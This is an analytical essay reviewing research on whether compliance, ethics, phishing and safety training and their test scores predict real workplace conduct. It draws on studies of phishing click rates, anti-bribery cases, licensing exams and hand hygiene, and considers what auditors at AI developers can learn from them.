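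Comparing click rates between companies is nearly meaningless because some test emails are harder to spot than others. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, found an average rate of 21% across 48 papers. The rate was 5.7% in the first experiment by Lain and colleagues and 5.1% in the study by Tóth and colleagues. A developer with a rate of 6% might have careful staff or test emails that were easy to spot. Kleitman, Law and Kay blame the lack of a standard measure for the conflicting research on which people are most susceptible, so they made their own 40-item task.

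It helps to grade the emails by difficulty, as Rozema and Davis did with the NIST Phish Scale, a US government method for rating how hard a phishing email is to spot. A simpler precaution is to send every team the same set of emails in random order, so that differences in difficulty even out between teams. Neither precaution would stop a company from choosing an easy set before an audit, so an auditor who sees a click rate should also ask to see the emails.

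In the first month of phishing tests at UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees clicked a phishing link. After eight months, 56% had clicked at least once, and hundreds of people who had avoided seven emails fell for the eighth. This cumulative figure deserves more attention because an attacker who wants a model's weights may need only one person to click. If each of 100 employees has an independent 5% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. Halving everyone's risk to 2.5% lowers it only to 92%.

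### Past clicks and past reports

Employees' past behaviour may predict clicks better than completed courses do. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 19,341 employees at a large research university who received up to 17 fake phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next in 20.0% of cases, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Employees who had reported one email reported the next in 42.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for those who hadn't.

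These gaps correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 for clicks and a little under 0.4 for reports. One click is therefore a weak predictor of the next. Four out of five people who clicked did not click the next time, and about three-quarters of those who clicked on any given email had not clicked on the previous one. One report is a much better predictor of another, and a longer record predicts better than a single result. If the correlation between any two emails is 0.1 and the emails are comparable, then by the standard formula for the reliability of a longer test, someone's click rate over ten emails should correlate at about 0.5 with their rate over another ten. Security teams should therefore be cautious about judging anyone on a single test.

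People might click repeatedly for two reasons. Some may be consistently more likely to click, perhaps because their jobs fill their inboxes with links from strangers. Or clicking once might make them more likely to click again, for instance by teaching them that nothing bad happens. These explanations are hard to separate using the records, because people who click also get the training page, so their earlier clicks affect both whether they click again and whether they have seen that page.

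Hydari and colleagues used two corrections. The first weights each record by how predictable the click was, so that a click by someone with a long history of clicking counts for less than a click by someone with a clean record. This weighting gives the clickers and non-clickers similar recorded histories. The second estimates each person's underlying tendency to click, partly from their department, their type of job and whether they clicked on the first email they ever received. The table shows how much a click appears to raise the chance of clicking on the next email under each approach.

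| Correction | Rise in the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points |
| Recorded history | 9.8 points |
| Recorded history, and stable differences in part | 7.1 points |
| Stable differences between people | 1.4 points |

Using both corrections gives a larger figure than using the second alone, probably because some stable differences between people remain in the combined model's 7.1 points. Standard software doesn't allow the weights alongside a separate tendency for each person, so the combined model uses recorded stand-ins such as the first click. Hydari and colleagues treat 7.1 points as an upper limit on the effect of the click and 1.4 points as a lower limit.

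The paper concludes that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between people. These differences account for 88% of the uncorrected 11.6 points at the lower limit, but only 39% at the upper limit. The range is wide, and the conclusion depends on the true value lying nearer the lower limit, which it may well do.

How a company should respond to people who click repeatedly depends on why they do it. If they have a stable tendency to click, another course is unlikely to change them, and they need better filters or a job that doesn't require opening attachments from strangers. If clicking once makes people more likely to click again, the company should look at what they see after the click. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page that followed were slightly more likely to click next time than people who closed it quickly, so time spent on training looks no better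 as an indicator than completing it.

Clicking on one phishing email also better predicts clicking on the next when both use the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. Under the combined model, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 11.1 percentage points if the next email used the same cues, and by 4.1 points if it shared none of them.

Hydari and colleagues did not split repeat reporting in the same way. Some of the gap between 42.6% and 4.1% may come simply from knowing where the report button is. That would still be useful to a security team, which wants the report whatever the reason.

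### Security questionnaires

A company could also ask staff about their habits, and two questionnaires for this are well known in research. The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q) covers what people know, think and say they do about matters such as passwords and email. The Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS) is shorter and covers how people say they usually handle passwords, updates, device locks and suspicious links.

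Both the HAIS-Q and SeBIS have some support. Parsons and colleagues (2017) gave the HAIS-Q to 112 university students who also took part in a laboratory phishing experiment, and those with higher scores did better in the experiment. *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?* (Egelman, Harbach and Peer, 2016) found that each part of SeBIS correlated with a matching behaviour. For example, people who scored high on awareness were better at recognising a phishing website, and those who scored high on passwords chose ones that were harder to crack.

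Those results are encouraging, and it helps that the questions closely matched the behaviour. But asking people to recognise a fake website again tests what they can do rather than what they usually do. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (Wash, Rader and Fennell, 2017) compared survey answers with records from people's own computers and found that the two agreed for only a few behaviours. An employee also has more reason than a student to give the answer the security team wants. If the company makes the survey anonymous to get honest answers, it can check them only against a team's record, not against each person's conduct. The evidence does not yet justify using either questionnaire in place of observing what people do.

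### From a fake click to a real break-in

Even a well-designed click rate measures clicks on fake emails. Whether it stands in for real break-ins depends on several further steps.

People who click on a test email often do nothing dangerous afterwards. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people clicked on 12.5% of the emails but entered a username and password in only 3.0% of cases where the test allowed it. In the first experiment by Lain and colleagues, by contrast, there were 73 dangerous actions for every 100 clicks, though this figure is somewhat too high because the company could not detect people who opened an attachment and went no further. Some people click to inspect a site before deciding whether to trust it, and some may type in a false password. The choice of measure can also affect whether training appears to work. In the 2024 experiment, the training page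 made no significant difference to repeat clicks but significantly reduced the number of times people gave up their passwords.

The test emails may also be quite different from the real phishing emails that reach staff, which are the ones the filters missed. UC San Diego Health had to configure its mail system to let the test emails through, because its filters would otherwise have quarantined many of them. The harm from a click also depends on the company's defences. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct website, or a physical security key, can make a careless click harmless. Ho and colleagues think money spent on these would probably do more than money spent on training. An AI developer that requires security keys could have a high click rate and still be hard to break into, at least by stealing passwords.

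None of these experiments followed people until a real attacker got in. Break-ins are too rare, and companies too reluctant to discuss them, for a study of a few thousand employees to connect each person's test results with losses. The click rate is a better metric than the completion rate because it measures conduct, but the conduct is narrow and its link to compromise is still an assumption. Nobody has shown that a researcher who ignores a fake parcel notice will also object when a manager wants to skip a safety test. Testing this would require a seeded test, which plants a realistic situation in normal work without notice.

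Reporting rates are a closer measure of real behaviour, because staff use the same button to report simulated and real phishing emails. In the last five months of the first experiment by Lain and colleagues, employees submitted 918 reports of real phishing emails, which the researchers traced to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 messages. About 68% of all reports were correct, and a second filter handled most of the rest, so the IT department had one or two a day to examine by hand.

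The speed of reporting matters at least as much as the number of reports. Around 10% of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real phishing campaign reached 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and one would probably do so within five minutes. The security team could then delete the message from the other 99 inboxes, which would protect people who might otherwise click.

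## Anti-bribery and ethics training

Good studies of anti-bribery and ethics training are scarce because researchers rarely see the conduct that employers want it to change. The person who pays a bribe and the person who accepts it both want to hide it, and often nobody else knows. A company that found no bribes last year may have honest staff, or staff who hide bribes well. Phishing is much easier to measure, because an employer can send everyone a fake phishing email and count the clicks the same day.

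*What works in anti-corruption*, a review by the Norwegian research centre U4, covers 55 studies from 2021 to 2025 of ways to reduce corruption. Only four are about integrity and ethics, and only one of those tested a training course. The reviewers also searched for studies of compliance in business and found none that met their criteria. An earlier review, *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, 2021), found 29 randomised experiments, but 25 took place in laboratories.

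### Attitudes, detected cases and games

Most researchers measure something easier than bribery, such as attitudes. In a survey of 200 business professionals, those who had taken anti-corruption training were more likely to reject common excuses for corrupt practices. Such answers can show that people have learned what their employer expects, but not whether they would turn down a bribe.

Detected cases, such as customer complaints, dismissals and prosecutions, concern real conduct. But misconduct often stays hidden for years, as Garrett and Mitchell point out in *Testing Compliance* (2020). Recorded cases can also rise while bribery falls, if a course teaches staff to recognise a suspicious payment and tells them where to report it.

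Researchers can also pay people to play a game in which cheating earns money. In a common version, each player tosses a coin four times in private and gets a small payment for every tail they report. Honest players average two tails, and about 6% of them get four. If 30% of a group report four, many of them must be lying, but nobody can tell which ones, so the game measures cheating in a group and reveals little about any one member. *Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which cheating in such games predicted absence among health workers in India and fare evasion in France. However, the games involve small sums, and no manager or business partner pressures the player.

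Formal rules can be a poor guide to behaviour. The OECD (2025) compared its indicators of countries' integrity systems with behavioural measures of bribery and found no significant correlation for most of the indicators, though transparency about lobbying was an exception. A comparison between countries has few data points, so it can easily miss a real link, and its results may not apply to companies. But a board that relies on its list of policies and courses makes much the same assumption as a government that relies on its anti-corruption laws.

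### The Morgan Stanley case

Garth Peterson was a managing director in Morgan Stanley's property business in China. According to an April 2012 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Morgan Stanley Managing Director Pleads Guilty*, Peterson encouraged the bank to sell an interest in a Shanghai building to a state-owned company. The real buyer was a shell company that Peterson controlled with a Chinese official and a Canadian lawyer. They bought the interest at a discount in 2006 and made an immediate paper profit of more than $2.5 million. Peterson pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal controls and was sentenced to nine months in prison, as Fox Business reported in *Ex-Morgan Stanley Exec Gets 9 Months for Bribery*.

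Between 2002 and 2008, Morgan Stanley trained Peterson seven times on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. It also reminded him to comply with the law at least 35 times and trained groups of its staff in Asia on anti-corruption policies 54 times. The Justice Department included these figures in its release and declined to take any action against the bank. A lawyer quoted by Compliance Week said the department had never before declined to pursue a company whose employee had broken this law.

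The training record evidently had legal value, though nobody outside the department can say how much. The release attributes the decision partly to the bank's whole system of internal controls, which also included random audits, transaction monitoring and checks on business partners. The bank had reported the matter itself and cooperated with the investigation, which may have mattered more than the training.

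Peterson's training record did not predict his conduct. Anyone judging by completed training would have counted him among the safe employees. *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Chen and Soltes, 2018) quotes his later explanation that you could give your name on a training call, get credit for attending, and then quietly hang up or do other work. He had a reason to belittle the training, since prosecutors had held it against him. But even close attention would probably not have helped, because Peterson lied to the bank about who was buying the building and so can hardly have thought that it would approve.

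One case cannot show whether training works. We know about Peterson because he was caught, and nobody has a list of colleagues who took the same courses and then refused to pay a bribe. Even training that halved the number of people who paid bribes would leave some offenders with perfect training records. The release also counts sessions held up to 2008, two years after the sale, so some of the seven may have come too late to prevent it.

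### Ethics questions in a licensing exam

The best evidence that the content of training can matter comes from American investment advisers. Many qualify by passing the Series 66 exam, which covers rules and ethics as well as technical material such as how investments work. In 2010 the weight of the rules and ethics questions fell from 80% to 50%. In *Can ethics be taught*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions of the exam but worked for the same employer in the same location and year. Those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

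The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives between 2007 and 2017, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Can ethics be taught* (2019). Ethics Unwrapped's *Can Ethics Be Taught*, a University of Texas commentary, says the misconduct records came largely from BrokerCheck, a public database of complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals, bankruptcies and court cases. The difference between the groups also appeared in a subset of 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit. Because people know theft is wrong without taking an exam, Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that the exam had affected what advisers saw as acceptable as well as which rules they knew.

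A quarter is a substantial effect for an exam, but the absolute difference is smaller than it sounds because only about 8% of advisers have any misconduct on their records (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught*). If eight in 100 advisers who took the newer exam eventually had a misconduct record, we might expect about six in 100 of those who took the older one to have one.

The two exams were not assigned at random. People who qualified before 2010 entered the profession in a different period from those who came later, and the researchers' adjustments for experience and other factors may not have removed every difference. The measure also leaves out undetected misconduct. I still put more weight on this study than on any survey of attitudes, because it follows a very large number of people for years and is based on what they did.

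The effect was largest among the least experienced advisers and small or absent among those with several years in the industry or earlier misconduct. It was also weaker at firms where misconduct was common, which suggests that colleagues can undo what advisers learn from an exam.

Everyone in the comparison had passed, so a firm could have reported that 100% of its advisers were qualified both before and after 2010 without revealing the change in exam content that mattered. Kowaleski and colleagues compared exams with different content, not people with different marks, so their result is no evidence that an adviser who scored 95% behaves better than one who scored 75%. The Series 66 is also an exam that people study for and can fail, with a qualification at stake. An auditor at an AI developer might learn more from the syllabus for new hires than from the pass rate.

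### Trials in companies and police forces

In *Does Compliance Training Decrease Corporate Misconduct*, Park (2020) matched a single large multinational's training records to internal allegations of misconduct. In-person training affected employees' behaviour, but only for two months, and Park found no evidence that video training had any effect. Training was also less effective where staff were under high pressure to perform or where public enforcement was weak.

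If the same holds at an AI developer, a yearly in-person course would make a difference for about two months of the year and a yearly video might make none, though both would produce the same completion rate. Allegations are an imperfect measure because a course may prompt people to make more of them, and the multinational Park studied may be unusual. Still, Park's result fits the finding at UC San Diego Health that staff who had just finished their security course clicked on phishing links as often as staff who were overdue for it.

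Many companies also ask staff to confirm that they have read a policy. Koebis, Oded and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less More*, tested whether reading one helps. They randomly assigned 1,235 employees of an international technology company to receive a traditional 19-page anti-bribery policy, a two-page version, a one-page illustrated summary, or nothing. Everyone then answered questions about the rules and played a bribery game for money. None of the documents improved knowledge of the rules or reduced corrupt choices.

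Employees' choices in the game were instead associated with what they believed to be the norm. This association is harder to interpret, because someone who has decided to pay a bribe may find it convenient to believe that everybody does. The experiment also tested a single reading of a document, not a course. But it gives a reason to doubt that a signed acknowledgement shows anything more than that the employee received the document. *The Unintended Effects of Ethical Decision Aids in Organizations*, a 2025 working paper, tests the reflective questions that many large companies give their staff, such as whether a decision would harm the company's reputation if it became public. In the first experiment, with 1,986 participants, showing people these questions also had no effect on their decisions.

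Some of the more encouraging results come from police forces. GI ACE (2022), a research programme on corruption, reported that ethics training made police officers in Bangladesh more willing to decline gifts. The finding comes from survey data on 1,404 officers, and U4 describes it as preliminary.

Harris and colleagues ran a more demanding trial in Ghana. They randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts around Accra and trained about half of the traffic officers in them. The two-day course had little in common with a compliance module. Officers discussed why they had joined the police, acted out difficult situations and worked on a shared identity as "Agents of Change". Before the training, the researchers asked officers to think of a number, roll a die and say whether the two matched. About 60% claimed a match, compared with the 17% expected by chance, so roughly half of those without a match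 must have lied.

Twenty months after the course, officers in the districts chosen for it cheated less in a coin-tossing game than officers elsewhere and expressed better attitudes towards citizens. Harris and colleagues also looked at cases, convictions and fines in the 17 districts with usable records, because traffic officers who take bribes presumably file fewer cases. These rose substantially, but mostly in the first three months.

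The district records suggest that most of the training's effect on the job had disappeared within 20 months, though an evaluator with only the game and the survey would have concluded that the training was still working. The records are weak evidence because they cover few districts and mix trained officers with untrained ones. Drivers may also have started to behave better, leaving fewer offences to record. But Harris and colleagues also found that lower-ranked officers in the trained districts were less likely to be promoted than their counterparts elsewhere, which could explain why the effect faded. Reporting colleagues' misconduct is the behaviour an AI developer would most like a course to encourage, and the training had no robust effect on it.

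### When people cheat on the quiz

A test score doesn't show what an employee knows if someone else supplied the answers. JD Supra's *Goldman Sachs Cheating Scandal* describes how newly hired analysts at Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan cheated on internal compliance tests during their induction. The tests were reportedly not difficult, but trainees took them unsupervised at the end of long days and saw them as a chore. Both banks dismissed the people they caught.

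Auditors have done the same on a larger scale. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Ernst & Young $100 million after the firm admitted that, over several years, many of its audit staff had cheated on the ethics part of accounting exams and on other courses. The firm also admitted misleading investigators about the cheating. In 2024 the American audit regulator fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million because staff had widely shared answers to compulsory training tests. Training records at both firms would have shown these staff as having passed.

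Cheating can make high scores a sign of higher risk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees copy the answers and get full marks, while 90 of the other 900 get full marks honestly. If the cheats have a 6% chance of breaking some other rule in the next year and everyone else has a 2% chance, the average risk among people with full marks is about 4%. That is twice the risk among lower scorers, so a manager who used the quiz to choose whom to trust would do worse than one who ignored it.

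Staff at an AI developer can paste the questions into a chatbot or have an AI agent, a model that can operate software, click through the whole course. The learning management system would record a date and a good mark either way. Some of this may be harmless, because an engineer who asks a chatbot where to report a suspicious request can do the same when a real one arrives. But the mark then shows only that the answer was easy to find, and the company has no record of whether the engineer read it.

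A supervised test would prevent most cheating, but it would take time and lose some goodwill among staff. An easier check is to look for courses finished implausibly fast. Cheating on a quiz is itself rule-breaking, so it might predict other rule-breaking better than the score does, although someone who rushes a dull course under deadline pressure may still be scrupulous about safety testing.

### Counting activity

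Hui Chen advised the Justice Department on companies' compliance programmes from 2015 to 2017, and Eugene Soltes studies them at Harvard Business School. They argue that companies mostly count what they have done and rarely find out whether it worked. Firms under investigation brought Chen large binders of policies but no evidence of having tested them. These firms also routinely reported how often they had trained the wrongdoers on the subject of the offence.

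Chen and Soltes cite a survey by Deloitte and Compliance Week in which only 70% of firms tried to measure the effectiveness of their programmes. The most common way to judge training was to see whether enough people, perhaps 90% or 95%, had finished it. Chen and Soltes call completion rates and training hours "entirely the wrong metrics" for this purpose. They want companies to start from the outcome each activity should produce. For training, that might be understanding of a policy, skill in handling a likely situation, or a change in behaviour. A good score after the course isn't enough to show that it improved understanding, because staff may already have known the answers.

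Garrett and Mitchell explain why sensible managers might prefer not to know whether their compliance programme works. A company that tests its programme may find that it fails, and then has a document that regulators, plaintiffs or journalists can use against it. The compliance staff who chose the programme have reputations to protect. Regulators could insist on testing, but a bad result would embarrass them too if they had imposed the programme in a settlement. Garrett and Mitchell call this the "compliance trap". In their review of Fortune 100 disclosures, almost all the companies described extensive compliance programmes, but few described any systematic attempt to assess the effects.

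Siemens pleaded guilty in 2008 after paying more than $1.4 billion in bribes. Outside monitors spent four years examining its new compliance programme. When journalists asked for the monitors' reports, the Justice Department opposed the request, arguing in part that competitors would get a free guide to what works. If the reports did contain such a guide, other companies could have used it to prevent bribery.

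Garrett and Mitchell propose that companies should have to report on their efforts to validate their compliance programmes, and that courts should not let opponents use those reports or the underlying data against them. A company could use this protection to hide evidence of wrongdoing. Without it, though, AI developers have a reason not to test their staff. A developer that publishes a 98% completion rate takes almost no risk, while one that tests its staff and finds that half of them would not report a suspicious request has created a record that could be used against it.

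The choice of courses may also be skewed. Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, argues that companies build programmes where enforcement has been heavy, as in bribery and data protection, and that these are often not the areas of greatest risk. A young AI developer could easily have a polished anti-bribery course but little training on when to stop a model's release, because prosecutors have brought bribery cases for decades but hardly any about releases.

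### What the Justice Department asks about training

When American prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they consider the quality of its compliance programme. In 2017 the Justice Department published *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, a list of questions for them to use, which Chen had drafted. On training, prosecutors ask how the company decided who needed which course, how it measured the effect, and whether employees know when to seek advice and would be willing to.

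The department has revised the document several times, and since 2020 its questions have included whether the company has evaluated how much training affects employees' behaviour or operations. The September 2024 edition kept that question and also has prosecutors ask whether the company tested employees on what they learned and what it did about those who failed. Prosecutors cannot answer any of these questions from a completion rate, and a test score shows them only that employees were tested.

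However, the questions set no standard of proof, and a company can respond with paperwork. Although the department had said the 2017 list was not a checklist, Soltes saw firms treat it as a manual and pick the data that made their programmes look effective. A compliance head should therefore expect prosecutors to ask about behaviour, but shouldn't assume they can tell whether an answer is good or just well presented.

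### Too few cases to test against

Compliance heads can reasonably reply that they detect too little misconduct to test a course against it. Suppose 2% of staff break a rule and get caught in a normal year, and a course reduces that by a quarter, as the ethics questions did for investment advisers. If a company with 2,000 staff gave the course to a random half, it could expect 15 cases in that half and 20 in the other. A gap of five often occurs by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need nearly 11,000 people in each half. If it caught only one person in 1,000 each year, which is more realistic for bribery, it would need about 220,000 in each half.

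By the same arithmetic, the company cannot show that its completion rate predicts bribery, so the reply does not support the usual figures. Garrett and Mitchell suggest that similar companies pool their data. Kowaleski and colleagues could detect their effect because BrokerCheck already covers a whole industry. If half a dozen AI developers with a few thousand staff each recorded violations in the same way, they might together be able to run the test with a 2% base rate within a year or two, but they would never have enough people to test for the rarer offences.

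The alternative is to measure something more common than a proven offence, such as the allegations Park used. U4's *Anti-corruption integrity training*, a separate guide, says that measuring the impact of such training is less difficult than people often assume. A company could count how often staff declare gifts or ask for advice before hiring a middleman, and compare teams that have had a new course with teams still waiting for it. Hundreds of these events may happen in a year, so a real change would show up. Even Peterson might well have declared routine gifts such as lunches, so the company would still have to find out whether people who declare their gifts are also less likely to take a bribe.

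## Safety training in hazardous work and in research

The evidence for training is strongest in work that can injure people or make them ill. Researchers can measure the effect of training by watching whether workers put on gloves or lift patients correctly, without waiting for accidents or relying on quizzes. Workers also have a reason to use what they learn, because they are often the ones who get hurt.

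### More and less engaging courses

*Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) pooled 95 studies covering 20,991 people and sorted the training by how much trainees took part. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least engaging. Feedback and programmed instruction, which teaches the material in steps, were in the middle. The most engaging methods were hands-on practice and behavioural modelling, in which trainees watch someone do the task properly and then try it themselves.

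Workers learned more from more engaging training, and it reduced accidents, illnesses and injuries more. Every kind of training improved behaviour. Burke and colleagues saw their results as a challenge to the growing use of passive computer-based courses, which include most compliance training.

When training methods are compared across different studies, the trade could explain part of the difference in results if hands-on courses are more common in some trades than in others. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) instead looked for trials that randomly assigned workers to more or less engaging versions of training. Only three trials of sufficient quality measured behaviour, and the more engaging version improved it by a negligible 0.06 standard deviations. These were weak tests of engagement, since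 each course lasted a single session. In another trial, nursing students who had seven sessions over three years had noticeably fewer skin problems than students who got an information sheet.

Burke (2011) later reported that engaging training methods work better than passive ones when the hazard is severe, but that the two work about equally well when it is mild. His explanation is that dread makes people take practice more seriously. AI developers say their models could cause severe harm, but a researcher who skips a safety test is in no personal danger, so it is unclear whether dread would have the same effect.

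### Safer behaviour, but few fewer injuries

Robson and colleagues also examined whether training works at all. They found 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007, most of which compared trained workers with untrained ones. The table shows the results from the trials they judged of fair or good quality.

| Outcome | Trials | Median effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 |
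| Attitudes and beliefs | 1 | 0.84 |
| Behaviour | 6 | 1.09 |
| Health, including injuries and symptoms | 5 | −0.04 |

The effect on behaviour is 1.09 standard deviations, far larger than any in the phishing trials. This means the average trained worker behaves more safely than about 86% of untrained workers. Trials that measured behaviour typically did so six months after the course, so the improvement was not short-lived.

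Some of the measured effect may come from workers overstating how safely they behave. Three of the six trials asked workers about their own behaviour, while the other three used observers. The overall median is based on 13 effects. Those measured by questionnaire have a median of 1.35, and those measured by observation have a median of about 0.3. The gap is partly a result of counting each effect separately, because four of the six observed effects come from one trial with university office staff. The other two trials with observers found effects of 1.16 and 1.25.

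The trial with the effect size of 1.25 gave nurses a computer course on avoiding blood-borne infections, with realistic problems to solve and feedback on their answers. Eight weeks later, observers found that these nurses followed the precautions much better than untrained colleagues. Only 60 nurses took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the trial suggests that a computer course can change behaviour if trainees have to make decisions in it, which is encouraging for companies that train people online.

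The health results are harder to interpret. Two of the five trials relied on office workers' reports of aches and pains, which have many causes besides posture. The other three showed very small benefits. In one of these, supermarket workers practised using box cutters for 15 minutes, and researchers counted injuries over the next year. Robson and colleagues recommend that employers keep training their staff but not expect large effects on health.

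Later reviews mostly confirm this pattern. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) pooled 157 studies in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* and found that training had smaller effects on less direct outcomes. The effect was 1.18 standard deviations for learning, 0.61 for use of the training on the job, 0.20 for the organisation's safety and 0.15 for individual health and well-being. The 0.61 is almost identical to the figure that Arthur and colleagues found for workplace training in general. The small positive effect on health is slightly more encouraging than the earlier review's finding.

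Bisbey and colleagues also found that training generally had weaker effects when it aimed to protect people outside the organisation rather than its own staff. Much of the safety training at an AI developer has this aim, because a dangerous model mostly puts people outside the company at risk.

*The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of safe behaviour. Compliance means doing what the employer requires, such as wearing safety gear. Participation means voluntary efforts to make the workplace safer. Across 100 samples of workers, training improved knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations but participation by only 0.25, the smallest of the five effects measured. For an engineer at an AI developer, challenging a rushed launch is closer to participation than to compliance.

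Even these figures may be too high, because 59 of the samples compared the same workers before and after training without a control group. Hutchinson and colleagues also found only three studies that reported accidents and injuries, too few to analyse. They found that behaviour improved less in high-risk industries, perhaps because people who can see the danger are already careful.

The review *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* describes a study that followed 755 young workers in France. Those who had learned about workplace safety at school had about half the injury rate of those who hadn't. The study did not assign the lessons at random, though, and the two groups may have gone into different jobs.

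### Safety knowledge as a predictor

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) comes closest to directly testing whether test scores predict safe conduct. It pools 90 studies of the factors associated with safe behaviour and with accidents. The table gives some of its average correlations for individual workers. A negative figure in the last column means the factor is associated with fewer accidents.

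| | Safe behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Safety motivation | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| Supervisor's support for safety | 0.30 | −0.12 |

By the same conversion as before, a correlation of 0.47 means that about 66 of every 100 workers with above-average knowledge also behave more safely than average, compared with 54 for the end-of-course quizzes in Alliger and colleagues. Christian and colleagues also give a higher estimate of 0.61, which corrects for measurement error. The 0.47 estimate is more relevant here because a company has to use quiz scores that contain that error.

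But hardly any of this evidence compares test results with observed conduct. The 0.47 comes from nine samples, with 2,893 people in total. In eight of them, workers reported both their own knowledge and their own behaviour. Workers who like to think of themselves as safe will probably say that they know the rules and follow them, and the two answers will correlate even if neither is accurate. The ninth sample, about 130 hazardous-waste workers, was the only one to take knowledge from records and behaviour from supervisors' ratings.

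Christian and colleagues doubt that self-reporting inflated their results much, because safety climate correlated slightly more strongly with accidents in official records than with accidents workers reported themselves. The hazardous-waste study also found little difference between how workers, colleagues and supervisors rated behaviour. These points are reasonable, but neither shows how closely scores on a company's real quiz would match a log of what people did.

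The correlation between knowledge and accidents is so near zero that it could easily be chance, but it comes from only 461 people, so a moderate link is still possible. We should also expect a weak link if knowledge prevents accidents only by changing behaviour, because safe behaviour itself had a correlation of only −0.25 with accidents, which can also result from faulty equipment and bad luck.

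Conscientious workers had fewer accidents, which fits the earlier example of the careless 400. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time, so all these correlations are only tentative evidence of cause.

### Training in responsible research

Research is the occupation closest to working at an AI developer. Many researchers take courses in the responsible conduct of research, which cover topics such as handling data, crediting authors, declaring conflicts of interest and not inventing results. Since 1990, the US National Institutes of Health has required many of the trainees it funds to take this instruction. In its 2009 policy, the agency recommends at least eight hours of contact time and states that an online course alone is not normally enough.

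Ethics courses improve test results. In *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?*, Watts, Medeiros and colleagues (2017) pooled 66 studies and found a moderate average benefit, mostly on measures such as knowledge and judgements about hypothetical cases. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) compared teaching methods across 30 studies. Courses worked best overall when they got learners emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Purely intellectual discussion of ethical problems, often seen as the gold standard, did significantly worse.

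Much less is known about later misconduct. *Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication* (Marusic, Wager and colleagues, 2016), a Cochrane review of 31 studies, judged the effect of this training on misconduct to be uncertain because the evidence was so poor. Training that included practical exercises and text-matching software may have reduced plagiarism, though the evidence for this was also weak. Plagiarism is a narrow offence and easy to check for, unlike dropping an inconvenient result, which a supervisor can rarely detect.

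Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2007) asked scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health directly about misbehaviour, and 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career researchers replied. Early-career researchers with ethics training were more likely to admit to problems with data. Mid-career researchers who had received both separate training courses and instruction built into their other work were less likely to admit to cutting corners or misusing funds. As with recorded bribery cases, a higher rate of admission may only mean that training taught people to recognise lapses.

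Mentoring also seemed to matter in this survey. Early-career researchers reported fewer problems if their mentors had discussed ethics with them, and more if their mentors had taught them about funding and how to survive in the profession. If the mentoring caused these differences, a manager at an AI developer could undo the effect of a good safety course by explaining what really gets people promoted.

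### Hand hygiene in hospitals

Hospital staff often know a rule but don't follow it. Doctors and nurses learn to clean their hands before and after touching a patient, and few would get a quiz question about it wrong. Erasmus, Daha and colleagues (2010) reviewed 96 studies of hand hygiene in hospitals and found that staff cleaned their hands on a median of 40% of the occasions when they should have. The rate was 32% for doctors and 48% for nurses, although doctors presumably know as much about infection as nurses do.

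Staff were also much less likely to clean their hands before touching a patient (21%) than afterwards (47%). Cleaning beforehand protects the patient, while cleaning afterwards also protects the staff member. Bisbey and colleagues similarly found that safety training has weaker effects when the people at risk are outsiders.

Self-reports don't reliably show how staff behave. O'Boyle, Henly and Larson (2001) compared what 120 nurses said about their hand hygiene with what observers saw, and found a correlation of only 0.21. The level of activity on the ward predicted observed hand hygiene better than the nurses' motivation did.

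Classes alone can have a short-lived effect. In an intensive care unit that Dubbert, Dolce and colleagues studied in 1990, nurses washed their hands more often after a series of classes, but slipped back within weeks. The rate rose again once the researchers started telling the nurses as a group about observed mistakes.

Observation has a weakness too, because people behave better when they know someone is watching, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. In *Do physicians clean their hands?*, Kovacs-Litman, Wong and colleagues (2016) had two students working on hospital wards secretly record hand hygiene. The table compares the students' figures with those from the hospital's own auditors, whom staff could recognise, over the same period.

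| | Recorded by known auditors | Recorded secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 73.2% | 54.2% |
| Nurses | 85.8% | 45.1% |
| All staff | 83.7% | 50.0% |

The official audit overstated compliance and wrongly ranked nurses above doctors, who did better than nurses when staff didn't know they were being audited. The students and the auditors may have seen different situations, but electronic records from another study also suggest that staff clean their hands more often when watched. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) found that staff used soap and gel dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight.

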